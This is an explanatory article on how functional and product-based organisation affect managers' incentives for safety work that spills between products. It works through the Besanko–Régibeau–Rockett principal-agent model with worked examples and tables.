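# Functional and product-based organisation, and how firms handle safety failures that spread between units

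## Two ways to group a firm's work, and the model used to compare them

Large firms have to decide which manager is responsible for which work. In a functional organisation, each senior manager runs one function, such as manufacturing, marketing or safety, for all the firm's products. In a product-based organisation, each senior manager runs one product and every function that serves it. Much of the older literature calls the first the U-form (unitary form), a centralised firm with functional departments, and the second the M-form (multidivisional form), a decentralised firm with divisions. The classic examples are two American carmakers, which Maskin, Qian and Xu describe in *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form* (2000). Before the Second World War, Ford had specialised departments for production, sales and purchasing, while General Motors under Alfred Sloan consisted of fairly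 self-contained divisions such as Chevrolet, Pontiac and Oldsmobile.

The choice matters for safety because safety work on one product often protects another. A manager who runs a single product gains from keeping that product safe, but may gain nothing when the same work protects a colleague's product. A single head of safety would be responsible for both products. A firm may still do better without one, because it has to give her a reason to work hard, often through pay, and firms generally find it easier to measure what a product earns than what a safety department earns.

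In *A Multi-Task Principal-Agent Approach to Organizational Form*, Besanko, Régibeau and Rockett (2005) built an economic model to weigh these considerations against each other. The firm in the model has two products, two functions and two managers, which is about the smallest firm that would still face the choice.

### Four tasks and two managers

Suppose a firm sells a cordless drill (product 1) and a cordless vacuum cleaner (product 2). Each needs work on safety (function X), such as testing batteries for overheating, and on features (function Y), such as designing a stronger motor. That makes four tasks. The effort put into the drill's safety is x₁ and the effort put into its features is y₁, while x₂ and y₂ are the same two efforts for the vacuum cleaner. The owner can pair the tasks in two ways.

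```
PRODUCT-BASED ORGANISATION

                    Owner
                      |
          +-----------+-----------+
          |                       |
    Head of drill          Head of vacuum cleaner
    safety    x₁           safety    x₂
    features  y₁           features  y₂


FUNCTIONAL ORGANISATION

                    Owner
                      |
          +-----------+-----------+
          |                       |
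    Head of safety         Head of features
    drill           x₁     drill           y₁
    vacuum cleaner  x₂     vacuum cleaner  y₂
```

Besanko and his co-authors assume that the firm has exactly two managers and that both are specialists. The owner can hire managers who know a product or managers who know a function, but nobody who can do all four tasks well.

Now suppose that the two products use similar batteries. The drill's engineers devise a test that also catches faults in the vacuum cleaner, which raises the vacuum cleaner's profit. A cross-unit externality, or spillover, is an effect like this one, of one unit's work on another unit's results, for which the firm neither charges nor pays the first unit. Internalising a spillover means making the person who causes it bear its consequences, so that this person considers them when making decisions. The owner could do this by giving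 the head of the drill unit a share of the vacuum cleaner's profit. She could also regroup the tasks so that one person looks after the batteries in both products and has a stake in both.

A battery fire may also burn down a neighbour's flat. Damage to people outside the firm is called outside harm, and it affects the firm's profits only through liability, regulation or lost custom. If the fire costs the neighbour 100 and the firm expects to pay 10 of that, a profit-seeking owner will consider only the 10, whichever structure the firm uses. Reorganising the firm can make someone inside it take account of the drill's effect on the vacuum cleaner, but not of the other 90 that the neighbour loses. The model of Besanko and his co-authors has no term for outside harm, so it ranks the two structures by the owner's profit.

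### Hidden effort and the price of risk

If the owner could observe how hard her managers worked on each task, she could order the effort she wanted. Besanko and colleagues point out that organisational structure would then have no effect on profit, so almost any economic study of structure has to start from something the owner cannot observe. In their model this is effort, which can represent how closely a manager supervises her staff, how carefully she chooses the mix of operating decisions in her area, or how well she selects investment projects.

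The standard remedy for hidden effort is incentive pay, which rises with results. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, explains why this is costly. Effort is a burden to the manager, so she needs an incentive to supply more than a base level of it. But the firm measures results imperfectly, so pay tied to results also varies with luck. A risk-averse manager will take the job only if the owner pays her extra for bearing that risk. This extra pay is called the risk premium.

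An owner must therefore weigh the extra effort that a larger share of measured profit draws out against the higher risk premium it requires. In Holmström's lecture slides, total surplus is the principal's benefit minus the agent's cost minus the cost of risk. The objective in the Besanko model has the same three parts.

When people have several tasks, a firm can also control their incentives through how it groups those tasks into jobs. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, observed that this choice does not arise in the standard model, where each person has one task.

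### Profits and what the firm can measure

In the simplest version of the model, where the two products are alike, the profits are

π₁ = βx₁ + γy₁ + θβx₂ + ξγy₂  (drill)

π₂ = βx₂ + γy₂ + θβx₁ + ξγy₁  (vacuum cleaner)

Here β is the amount that one unit of safety effort adds to the profit of the product it is meant for, and γ is the corresponding amount for features. The spillover parameters, θ for safety and ξ for features, lie between 0 and 1. They measure how much work on one product adds to the other product's profit, as a fraction of what the same work on that other product would add. With θ = 0.5, an hour of safety work on the drill's batteries adds half as much to the vacuum cleaner's profit as an hour on the vacuum cleaner's own batteries. The full model also lets β and γ differ between products.

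These equations do not allow negative spillovers, so the model cannot represent work on one product that makes the other more dangerous. They also add the terms together, so a unit of safety effort is worth β regardless of how much effort goes into features. In many real products, new features create new hazards, which makes safety work more valuable when feature work is moving fast.

The firm does not see π₁ and π₂ themselves. Its accounts give it two noisy figures,

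π̃₁ = π₁ + ε₁ and π̃₂ = π₂ + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are errors that average out to zero, follow a normal distribution, and have the same variance σ². The errors may include luck in the market as well as mistakes in the books. Their correlation is ρ. If a warm spring lifts the sales of both products at once, ρ is positive. If shoppers switch unpredictably between the two, it is negative. The normal distribution suits ordinary swings in sales better than it suits battery fires, which are rare and very expensive when they come.

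The owner has only these two figures to go on when she sets pay. She has no figure for what safety work or features work contributed. The model relies heavily on this assumption, and Besanko and his co-authors defend it by comparing what an accountant would have to do to measure a product's performance and a department's. To work out a product's profit, the accountant has to assign costs to products, which is not easy. But the firm can put products with shared costs into the same unit, and techniques such as activity-based costing (which traces overheads to the activities that cause them) help with the rest. Revenue is simple, because customers pay for drills. Nobody outside the firm buys "safety for drills and vacuum cleaners", so there are no sales from which to work out the safety department's revenue. Besanko and his co-authors add that few firms have developed reliable measures of how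 a functional area performs.

The working-paper version, *A Multi-Task Principal-Agent Approach to Organizational Form* (Besanko, Régibeau and Rockett, 2000), supports the point with a passage from the economist Jean Tirole. According to Tirole, top management can control functional divisions either by rewarding each one for its output, which requires separating contributions that may be hard to tell apart, or by supervising them directly, which is practical only in a small firm.

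The assumption seems reasonable for most firms, though it is a matter of degree. In the model it is absolute, so a product's profit can be measured with some noise, but a function's contribution cannot be measured at all.

### Pay and preferences

Each manager's pay is a straight-line function of the two measured profits:

W = w₀ + aπ̃₁ + bπ̃₂.

A manager's pay has a fixed part, w₀, and two incentive slopes, a and b. Her pay rises by a when the drill's measured profit rises by one unit, and by b when the vacuum cleaner's does. The owner can choose different slopes for each manager, and a slope may be negative. Earlier work by Holmström and Milgrom had shown that a linear contract like this is the best one available, given normally distributed errors and the particular form of risk aversion in the model.

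A manager's well-being is her expected pay, less her risk premium, less the cost of her effort. The risk premium is

(r/2) × σ²(a² + 2ρab + b²),

where r measures how strongly she dislikes risk and the rest is the variance of her pay. It grows with the square of the slopes, so doubling both slopes quadruples the premium. For the head of the drill, the cost of effort is

½(x₁² + y₁² + 2δx₁y₁).

For the head of safety, x₂ replaces y₁. The parameter δ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, measures effort competition, or how much effort on one task makes effort on the manager's other task more costly (the source paper's term is "diseconomies of span"). At δ = 0, the two tasks do not interfere. As δ approaches 1, the cost comes to depend only on the manager's total effort, so each hour spent on batteries leaves one hour less for motors.

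### How a manager responds to her slopes

A manager raises her effort on a task until one more unit would cost her as much as it adds to her expected pay. Consider the head of the drill. One more unit of safety effort raises the drill's profit by β, of which she receives a, and the vacuum cleaner's profit by θβ, of which she receives b. Her two conditions are

x₁ + δy₁ = β(a + θb)

y₁ + δx₁ = γ(a + ξb).

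The left-hand side is the extra cost and the right-hand side is the gain in pay. When b = 0, the spillover parameters drop out and she ignores the vacuum cleaner. When b = a, she gives a unit of the other product's profit the same weight as a unit of her own product's.

The head of safety, in the functional chart, faces a different pair:

x₁ + δx₂ = β(a + θb)

x₂ + δx₁ = β(θa + b).

If δ = 0 and the owner ties her pay to the drill alone (b = 0), her effort on the vacuum cleaner is βθa. She works on it only to the extent that this helps the drill, and not at all when θ = 0. If the owner wants her to care about both products for their own sake, both slopes must be positive. The conditions for the head of features have the same form, with γ and ξ in place of β and θ.

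The charts also differ in whether the owner can set separate incentives for safety and features. In the product-based chart, the head of the drill has one pair of slopes for both her safety work and her features work. When the spillovers are equal (θ = ξ) and δ is zero, the ratio of her efforts is always β to γ, whatever the owner does. In the functional chart, different people handle safety and features, so the owner can give them different slopes. This ability to vary incentives by function is called incentive flexibility.

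### How the owner sets the slopes

The owner does not mind risk. She sets the fixed part w₀ just high enough for each manager to accept the job, so she ends up bearing all their costs. Her expected profit is total expected profit minus both managers' risk premiums and effort costs. She picks the slopes that maximise this, knowing how each manager will respond.

A small case shows the calculation. Take the head of the drill with no spillovers, no effort competition and uncorrelated errors, and let β = γ = 1 and rσ² = 2 (a value that Besanko and his co-authors use in their own numerical examples). There is no reason to tie her pay to the vacuum cleaner, so b = 0. Her conditions give x₁ = y₁ = a. The drill earns 2a, her effort costs a², and her risk premium is also a². The owner is left with

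2a − 2a²,

which is greatest at a = ½, where it equals ½. A slope of zero leaves the owner with nothing, because the manager does no work beyond the base level. A slope of 1 also leaves nothing: the manager works twice as hard as at ½, and her effort cost and risk premium together use up everything she adds. Without the risk premium the owner's share would be 2a − a², the best slope would be 1, and she would keep 1 instead of ½.

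For any values of β and γ, the best slope in this case is (β² + γ²)/(β² + γ² + rσ²). It falls as the manager becomes more risk-averse or the accounts become noisier, and it rises as effort becomes more productive. *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Holmström's work, likewise explains that when a worker is more risk-averse, the firm ties pay less closely to performance and raises the base wage, which acts as a kind of insurance.

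The general solution, with spillovers, correlation and effort competition, has the same shape but uses matrices. Each manager's pair of slopes is

(M + rΩ)⁻¹Mu.

M is a two-by-two matrix. Each entry is the increase in one product's expected profit, through this manager's effort, when the owner raises one of the manager's slopes by one unit. Ω contains the variances and the covariance of the two measurement errors, and u is (1, 1) because the owner values a unit of profit equally from either product. The same formula applies to both charts, and regrouping the tasks changes M but not Ω, r or u.

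### What the comparison holds fixed

This argument differs from the one in the debate over the U-form and the M-form, where the two forms differ in who makes decisions as well as in how tasks are grouped. In a U-form firm, headquarters makes most decisions. This helps it coordinate across products, monitor its top managers and exploit economies of scale, but it also overloads headquarters. In an M-form firm, division heads decide. They are closer to the facts, and fewer questions have to wait for headquarters.

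Besanko and colleagues exclude all of this from their model. Both of their structures have the same number of levels, the same number of tasks per manager and the same degree of decentralisation. There are no economies of scale, because profit is a linear function of effort. Information is also held fixed, since the owner sees the same two profit figures whichever structure she chooses. In the model of Maskin and colleagues, by contrast, different structures produce different evidence about how well managers have done. There the M-form tends to provide better incentives when two regional managers face more similar conditions than two industry managers do, because comparing the managers then removes more of the effect of luck.

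The two structures in the model differ only in who does which tasks, so if one earns more than the other, that must be the cause. A real reorganisation almost always changes other things at the same time. A firm that creates a central safety department usually moves decisions to the centre as well, and may start to collect data that no product head collected before. The model can isolate the effect of who does which tasks, but it cannot predict the net result of such a change, and the authors say that it is not a complete theory of organisational structure.

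### Why structure needs risk in order to matter

Holmström calls an outcome "first best" when it is as good as the one the owner could get if she could enforce any level of effort at no cost. He lists cases in which incentive pay achieves this, such as when there is no uncertainty or when the manager does not mind risk. In the second case, the owner can in effect rent the business to the manager, who pays a fixed sum and keeps whatever the business earns.

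Both cases carry over to the two charts. If σ² = 0 the accounts are exact, and if r = 0 the managers are indifferent to risk. Either way the term rΩ vanishes from the formula for the slopes, which reduces to (1, 1). Every manager receives the whole of any change in the profit of both products. When M has no inverse, several pairs of slopes produce the same efforts, and (1, 1) is still among them. Putting a = b = 1 and δ = 0 into the managers' conditions gives, under the product chart and the functional chart alike,

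x₁ = x₂ = β(1 + θ) and y₁ = y₂ = γ(1 + ξ).

These are the efforts the owner would have ordered if she could. The factor 1 + θ shows that the managers fully internalise the safety spillover, and the organisation chart plays no part in this.

With β = γ = 1, θ = 0.5 and ξ = 0, safety effort is 1.5 on each product and features effort is 1. The firm earns 6.5, the managers' effort costs 3.25 in total, and the owner keeps the other 3.25 under either structure. This result depends on pay that covers both products. If the owner chose the product structure and gave each head a pay slope of 1 on her own product and nothing on the other, safety effort would drop from 1.5 to 1 and the owner would keep only 3.

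Under the contracts that achieve the first best, each of the two managers collects the firm's entire profit of 6.5, so the owner pays out 13 on earnings of 6.5 and recovers the money through the fixed part of pay, w₀. Under the product chart w₀ is −4.875, meaning that each head pays the owner 4.875 for her job. A risk-averse manager in a firm with noisy accounts would demand a large premium to accept these terms, and that premium forces slopes down and makes the choice of chart matter. Besanko and his co-authors note that their results would also hold if managers were indifferent to risk but learned something private after signing the contract that affected how much effort they chose to supply. The results could therefore hold even if senior managers are rich enough not to mind a bad year.

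Effort competition adds a qualification. When δ is above zero, each structure still reaches the best outcome possible for its own pairing of tasks, but the two best outcomes need not be equal. The product chart comes out ahead by

δ[β(1 + θ) − γ(1 + ξ)]² / (1 − δ²),

as long as both efforts are positive. This is zero only if δ is zero or the two functions are equally valuable once spillovers are counted. With the numbers above and δ = 0.5, the owner keeps about 2.33 under the product chart and 2.17 under the functional one. The head of the drill has one large task and one small one, while the head of safety has two large ones that get in each other's way. The difference comes from the cost of the work itself, and it would remain if the owner could see and order every hour of it.

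## The case for product divisions

The case for product divisions began with the history of large American companies. Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1969, first published in 1962) examined four that had each independently developed a decentralised structure: du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears, Roebuck. According to London Business School's *Strategy and structure redux*, he concluded that market demand led firms to multiply their product lines, which moved them from a single functional organisation to a looser structure of divisions.

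At du Pont, which had functional departments until 1921, top administrators spent most of their time on daily operations. When the company diversified, their workload grew and they knew little about what was happening across the firm. Du Pont responded by giving divisions control of operations in their own markets, while the centre kept responsibility for planning and allocating resources.

The economist Oliver Williamson turned this into a general argument in *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975). As Maskin and colleagues summarise it, daily operating decisions may overload the chief executive of a functional firm, so that she cannot concentrate on strategy.

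The same reasoning applies to decisions about safety. Suppose the drill's battery runs hot in testing, and a redesign would delay the new motor by three months. In a functional firm, the head of safety wants the redesign, the head of features wants the launch, and only the owner has authority over both. In a product-based firm, the head of the drill division can decide, and she probably knows the drill better than the owner does. An owner with two products can settle such disputes as they arise, but an owner with fifty will have a backlog, which may delay a decision about a dangerous battery.

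Product divisions also make it clear who is responsible. If the drill catches fire, the head of the drill division has to answer for it. In the functional firm, the head of safety can blame a late change to the motor, and the head of features can reply that the safety department approved the change.

Economists have usually described this as a team problem. If an owner cannot tell what each functional head added to the drill's profit and has to divide that profit among them, each head receives only part of what her work adds and is tempted to leave the work to others. Besanko and colleagues point out that their result does not depend on this problem, because the owner in their model can recover the cost of steep slopes through w₀ and so does not have to divide the profit. Product divisions still do better when the tasks are alike, because they expose managers to less risk.

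### One profit figure or two

According to the paper's first proposition, a firm earns strictly more under the product-based organisation if its four tasks are equally productive and its spillovers are the same in both functions. The exceptions are when the spillovers are complete (θ = ξ = 1) or the errors in the two profit figures are perfectly negatively correlated (ρ = −1).

The simplest case has β = γ = 1, rσ² = 2, and no spillovers, correlation or effort competition. As calculated earlier, the owner then gives the head of the drill division a pay slope of ½ on the drill's profit and zero on the vacuum cleaner's, and keeps a surplus of ½. The head of the vacuum cleaner division also brings in a surplus of ½, so the total is 1.00.

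The head of safety needs two positive slopes, and since the products are alike, the best ones are equal. Call them both s. She then puts an effort of s into each product and adds 2s to profit. Her effort costs s², and her risk premium is s² for each of the two figures. The owner is left with

2s − s² − 2s² = 2s − 3s²,

which is greatest at s = ⅓, where it equals ⅓. The head of features brings in the same, for a total of 0.67.

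The corresponding expression for a product head was 2a − 2a². She does as much work for a given slope as a functional head does, but tying her pay to one noisy figure motivates both of her tasks. For any given level of effort, the functional organisation therefore costs the owner twice as much in risk premiums. The owner sets lower slopes there, and the managers work less. Safety effort is ½ on each product under product heads and ⅓ under a head of safety. If the owner could order the work, she would ask for an effort of 1 on every task and keep 2. Both structures leave her with much less than that.

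Hiring more managers does not remove the problem. Besanko and colleagues also consider a firm with four managers, one for each task. Using the numbers above, this firm also earns 0.67 if recruiting the extra managers costs nothing. Each manager's pay depends on only one profit figure, but the owner must compensate four people for bearing risk.

This result is related to an earlier one by Holmström and Milgrom, that two people should never share responsibility for a task. If running the drill counts as one job and running the vacuum cleaner as another, the functional organisation splits each job between two managers. Holmström and Milgrom's result relied on effort competition, whereas here the disadvantage of sharing comes from the firm's accounts and arises even when δ is zero.

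The result assumes that safety work shows up in measured profit as fully as features work does, which favours both structures. It also assumes normally distributed errors, which fit battery fires poorly, as noted earlier. Besanko and colleagues see no reason why dropping normality should change the analysis significantly, although it would make more complicated contracts worthwhile. A functional head's pay would still have to depend on both products, but the size of the advantage would probably change.

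### When the two products' profits move together

So far, the owner has had no reason to tie the drill head's pay to the vacuum cleaner. Correlation provides one. Without spillovers, the slope b on the other product has no effect on a product head's effort, so the owner can choose it purely to reduce risk. The risk premium with rσ² = 2 is

a² + 2ρab + b²,

which is smallest at b = −ρa, where it equals a²(1 − ρ²). When ρ is positive, the head of the drill loses some pay if the vacuum cleaner does well.

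The owner cannot protect the head of safety in this way, because a negative slope on the vacuum cleaner would remove her reason to make it safe. She needs two positive slopes, and if the two profits rise and fall together, so do both parts of her variable pay. Her risk premium is 2s²(1 + ρ). The same steps as before give a total surplus of 2/(2 − ρ²) for the product-based organisation and 2/(3 + 2ρ) for the functional one.

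| Correlation ρ | Product-based | Functional |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

At ρ = 0.5, the pay of the head of the drill has slopes of about 0.57 on her own product's profit and −0.29 on the other's. If a warm spring adds 100 to the measured profit of each product, her pay rises by about 29. The head of safety, with two slopes of 0.25, gets a rise of 50, although her incentive to work is less than half as strong. Products that share customers and a brand probably have positively correlated profits more often than not, so this part of the argument favours product divisions in many ordinary firms.

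Besanko and colleagues call the negative slope a sort of yardstick competition, in which the firm judges a manager's results against those of someone in a similar position. In the model of Maskin and colleagues, the firm's structure determines which managers it can compare. Their main example is a planned economy with two regions and two industries, where a regional manager might prepare for floods and an industry manager for locusts. They add that the regions could also be two models of car, and the industries two departments such as production and purchasing.

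Their model compares structures by how much luck remains in one manager's results after headquarters has compared them with a colleague's, which statisticians call the conditional variance. If it is lower for regional managers than for industry managers, a regional structure can reproduce any incentive scheme that an industrial structure could offer, whatever the managers' attitudes to risk. In the symmetric case, the test is whether the variance of the regional shocks minus their covariance is no greater than the same difference for the industrial shocks. Regions can therefore have large shocks and still be easy to compare if the shocks hit them together.

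Maskin and colleagues tested the condition using data on 520 Chinese state-owned enterprises from 1986 to 1991. They estimated the shocks to provinces and to three industries (machinery, chemicals and textiles), and compared the conditional variances. Both variances were lower for the regional structure in 44 of 63 comparisons, and one was lower in the other 19. When they grouped the provinces into larger regions, both were lower in 25 of 36 comparisons. No comparison in either set had both variances higher for the regional structure.

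This is fairly weak evidence. Six years of data were too few for a formal test, and the 63 comparisons reuse the same firms, because the authors took seven groups of three provinces and varied which province and industry served as the benchmark. They did find signs that China's government was making such comparisons. Provinces whose growth ranking improved between 1976 and 1986 tended to move up in the ranking of Central Committee members per head between 1977 and 1987. It seems reasonable to expect that two product heads are also easier to compare than a head of safety and a head of features, but the Chinese data concern output and don't show that managers' safety records would be as easy to compare.

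### Competition for capital

Product heads also compete for money to invest. *Incentives, Capital Budgeting, and Organizational Structure* (de Motta and Ortega, 2013) models this competition. In the model, managers receive no performance pay but want to run large units, so they work to impress the people who provide the funds. Investors decide how much the whole firm gets based on its results, and headquarters then divides the money among products according to how promising each one looks.

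A functional head has a stake in every product, so she neither gains nor loses when headquarters moves money from drills to vacuum cleaners. She can gain only by raising the firm's total funds, which she shares with the other units. A product head also gains from raising the total, and she can win a larger share of it for her own product. As the number of products grows, the motive to raise the total weakens under both structures, but product heads compete harder for their shares. De Motta and Ortega conclude that product divisions become more attractive as firms grow and diversify. Unlike the other two models, theirs does not rely on either structure being better at rewarding managers through pay.

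The contest discourages cooperation, because a product head who helps a colleague also helps a rival. Let ψ be the value of an hour spent helping the whole firm, relative to an hour spent on one's own unit, and suppose that there are two products and that investors judge results as accurately as headquarters does. In suitable units, as long as ψ is below 2, product heads supply an effort of 1, all of it on their own products, where it is worth 1. Functional heads supply an effort of only ψ/2, but all of it helps the whole firm, so it is worth ψ²/2. Product divisions therefore do better when ψ is 1.2, since functional heads' effort is then worth 0.72, but worse when ψ is 1.8 and that effort is worth 1.62. A strong shared brand is one reason cooperation may be this valuable.

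### Do product heads ignore the other products?

When a drill and a vacuum cleaner share a battery, safety work by one product division also benefits the other. The division heads will do too little of this work if the owner pays each of them only on their own product's profit. To encourage more of it, the owner can also pay the head of the drill division partly on the vacuum cleaner's profit.

The table gives total surplus when both functions have the same spillover (θ = ξ), with ρ = 0 and the other numbers as before.

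| Spillover θ = ξ | Product heads, paid on own product only | Product heads, best pay on both | Functional heads | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.37 | 3.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.38 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 8.00 |

At θ = 0.5, the best contract ties the pay of the head of the drill to her own product with a slope of 0.67 and to the other product with a slope of 0.33. She then puts 0.83 into safety, compared with 0.75 if her pay depends on the drill alone and 0.79 for each product under a head of safety. At this θ, the product-based organisation therefore does better than the functional one only if each head's pay also depends on the other product. If pay depends only on a head's own product, the product-based organisation falls behind once θ exceeds about 0.41.

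Even with the best contracts, spillovers shrink the product form's lead. To obtain an effort of e on each of a manager's tasks, the owner has to pay a risk premium of e²/(1 + θ²) to a product head and 2e²/(1 + θ)² to a functional head. The product head's premium is the smaller one because

2(1 + θ²) − (1 + θ)² = (1 − θ)²,

which is positive until θ reaches 1. At that point all work raises both profit figures equally, whichever product it was meant for, and it no longer matters who does it.

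Paying product heads on each other's results also makes their pay riskier. At θ = 0.5, the slope on the vacuum cleaner accounts for 0.11 of the drill head's risk premium of 0.56. A small amount of such pay costs the owner almost nothing, because the premium grows with the square of the slope.

The cost is greater when profits are positively correlated, because the owner wants the slope on the other product to be negative as insurance but positive as a reward for helping. With ρ = θ = 0.5, these aims cancel out and the best slope is zero. The product-based organisation still leads, by 2.25 to 1.93, but without the insurance that made correlation so useful to it.

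If ρ is greater than θ, the best slope is negative, so the head of the drill division loses pay when the vacuum cleaner does well, even if her own battery test is the reason. This does little harm in the model, because she cannot choose how far her work spreads. A real manager can often choose whether to share a test with colleagues, and this contract would give her a reason not to.

All of these comparisons assume that the two functions are equally valuable and have equal spillovers. If safety work helps other products much more than feature work does, the functional organisation can earn more.

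## The case for functional departments

Besanko and colleagues base their case for functional departments on incentive flexibility, the owner's ability to reward safety and features at different rates. This is useful when one kind of work is worth more to the firm than the other, because the owner then wants to reward it at a higher rate.

Economists more often defend functional departments on other grounds, chiefly economies of scale. One large battery laboratory, for example, may cost less to run than two small ones. In *A Double Moral Hazard Model of Organization Design*, Berkovitch, Israel and Spiegel (2010) review several earlier models that give the functional form some advantage of this kind. In one by Aghion and Tirole, specialisation saves on training. In one by Rotemberg, the firm can better control people who all do the same task. Besanko and colleagues leave out economies of scale,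 so any advantage they find for functional departments must come from pay.

### Separate slopes for safety and features

Suppose that safety effort is three times as productive as features effort (β = 3 and γ = 1), with no spillovers, correlation or effort competition, and rσ² = 2. The paper gives no figures for this firm, so those here are calculated from its formulas. In the functional organisation, the best slope on each product is β²/(β² + rσ²), or 0.82, for the head of safety and 0.33 for the head of features. In the product-based organisation, the head of the drill has a slope of 0.83 for both safety and features. The product-based organisation still earns more (8.33 against 7.70), because each of its heads bears the risk of one profit figure instead of two.

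In an appendix, Besanko and colleagues isolate the effect of flexibility by cancelling this advantage. They assume that product heads are twice as risk-averse as functional heads, so the two structures would earn the same if β and γ were both 1. With β = 3, the product head's best slope drops to 0.71, which is less than the owner would choose for safety and more than twice what she would choose for features. The product-based organisation then earns 7.14, against 7.70 for the functional one. Besanko and colleagues also prove that the product-based organisation's relative performance gets worse as one function becomes more dominant. They compare the owner's wish for separate slopes to a monopolist's preference for charging less to customers who are more sensitive to price.

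There is no reason to think that real product heads are twice as risk-averse, so in practice flexibility has to be worth more than the extra risk it brings. When errors are uncorrelated and there are no spillovers, flexibility is never worth more than that risk, no matter how dominant one function becomes.

### One dominant function

The paper's second proposition gives the conditions under which flexibility can make the functional organisation more profitable. It assumes that both functions have the same incomplete spillover (θ = ξ) and that the errors in the two profit figures are not perfectly negatively correlated. Under these assumptions, the functional organisation always earns more if the spillover is above a critical level and one function is sufficiently more productive than the other. If the errors are negatively correlated enough and risk is costly enough, a large productivity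 gap is sufficient even without spillovers.

As in the symmetric case, both conditions reduce the penalty for tying a manager's pay to two products.

With ρ = δ = 0, the proof implies that the critical spillover solves

(1 − θ²)² = 2rσ²θ,

which gives about 0.23 when rσ² = 2. Without spillovers, the correlation has to be below −1/(rσ²), or −0.5 for the same value.

Besanko and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a firm in which one function is three times as productive as the other, θ = ξ = 0.5, rσ² = 2 and ρ = 0. The functional organisation earns 19.62 and the product-based organisation 19.40, a lead of about 1% for a fairly large difference between the functions. By the same formulas, the functional organisation earns more only when the stronger function is more than about 1.9 times as productive as the weaker one.

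The paper does not report the effort levels behind these totals, which differ much more than the totals do. Under functional heads, managers put 4.10 into the stronger function on each product and 0.79 into the weaker one. Under product heads, they put in 3.88 and 1.29. An owner who could order the work would ask for 4.5 and 1.5. The functional organisation comes closer to this on the work that matters most for profit, but falls considerably further short on the rest.

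The formulas are the same whichever function is stronger. Functional departments raise safety effort if safety is the stronger function, but if features are stronger, they cut safety effort by almost 40%, and the firm is more profitable as a result. Besanko and colleagues conclude that a firm should organise around its core competence, citing marketing at Procter & Gamble and research at Hewlett-Packard as dominant functions. A firm that makes its money from new features could follow this advice and end up with a safety department whose head has little reason to work hard.

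A function can matter more for one product than for another. Corning, the paper's example, sold medical instruments and cookware, and probably depended more on marketing for the cookware. Functional departments can in principle handle this, because the owner can tie each functional head more closely to the product where her work matters most. But in the paper's simulations with uncorrelated errors, the product-based organisation did better at every spillover below 1, however uneven the pairings of functions and products. Spillovers also help functional departments less in this case, because they make it less important which product a piece of work was meant for.

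The same logic can favour a mixture of the two charts. If the drill's safety and features were equally valuable, but the vacuum cleaner's safety mattered much more than its features, the owner might use three managers instead of two, giving the drill to one and splitting the vacuum cleaner between the others.

### When only safety work spills over

Safety work and feature work can also differ in how much they benefit other products. Testing the drill's battery also protects the vacuum cleaner, while a stronger drill motor doesn't improve it. The paper's third proposition covers this case. It assumes that all four tasks are equally productive, that there is no effort competition, and that only one function has spillovers. The proof also sets ρ to zero. Under these assumptions, the functional organisation earns more than the product-based one if the spillovers are large enough.

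As θ rises while ξ stays at zero, safety work becomes more valuable to the firm than features work, so the owner wants a steeper slope for safety. Product heads then also need a stake in each other's profits, which reduces their advantage in bearing risk.

The paper proves the result without giving numerical values. The values in the table are calculated from its formulas, with β = γ = 1, ξ = ρ = δ = 0 and rσ² = 2. Efforts are per product.

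| Safety spillover θ | Surplus: product | Surplus: functional | Safety effort: product | Safety effort: functional | Features effort: product | Features effort: functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
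| 0.8 | 2.27 | 2.34 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 1.09 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The functional organisation becomes more profitable than the product-based one at a spillover of about 0.70. At θ = 0.8, it raises safety effort from 0.91 to 1.11 and cuts features effort from 0.63 to 0.33. Its head of safety has a slope of 0.62 on each product, while its head of features has 0.33. Profit is only about 3% higher, and even with complete safety spillovers the gain is about 6%. Factors the model leaves out, such as delays while decisions wait for headquarters, could easily outweigh gains this small.

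Product heads remain the better choice for as long as they do because unequal spillovers let the owner reward safety separately from features. Of the work done on the drill, only safety affects the vacuum cleaner's profit, so a slope on that profit rewards the head of the drill for safety alone. At θ = 0.8, the owner gives her a slope of 0.63 on the drill's profit and 0.35 on the vacuum cleaner's, and she puts nearly 50% more effort into safety than into features. When the two spillovers are equal, the owner can't do this, because a slope on the second product's profit rewards both functions equally.

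Safety effort is higher under functional heads than in product divisions once the spillover reaches about 0.31, but functional departments become more profitable only at 0.70. Between these values, an owner who cares only about profit will choose product divisions, which produce less safety effort, even though both structures fall well short of the effort she would order if she could.

This matters most for people outside the firm. At θ = 0.5, functional departments cost the owner about 0.13 in surplus and produce about 0.19 more safety effort across the two products. If each unit of safety effort also spares outsiders more than about 0.67 in harm that the firm would not have paid for, the owner and the outsiders together would be better off with functional departments. That harm would not have to be especially large, since a unit of safety effort adds 1.5 to the firm's own profit. The calculation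 ignores any benefit customers get from features beyond what they pay for them.

### How firm is the 0.70 threshold?

The threshold depends on how costly risk is. Let X = rσ²/β², which rises with the noise in the accounts and with the managers' dislike of risk. According to the condition in Besanko and colleagues' proof, the functional organisation earns more when

2(1 + X)θ³ + (3 + 4X)θ² − 2θ − 2(1 + X) > 0.

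Solving this for different values of X gives the spillover at which the ranking changes:

| Cost of risk X | Spillover at which the functional form overtakes |
|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.64 |
| very large | 0.62 |

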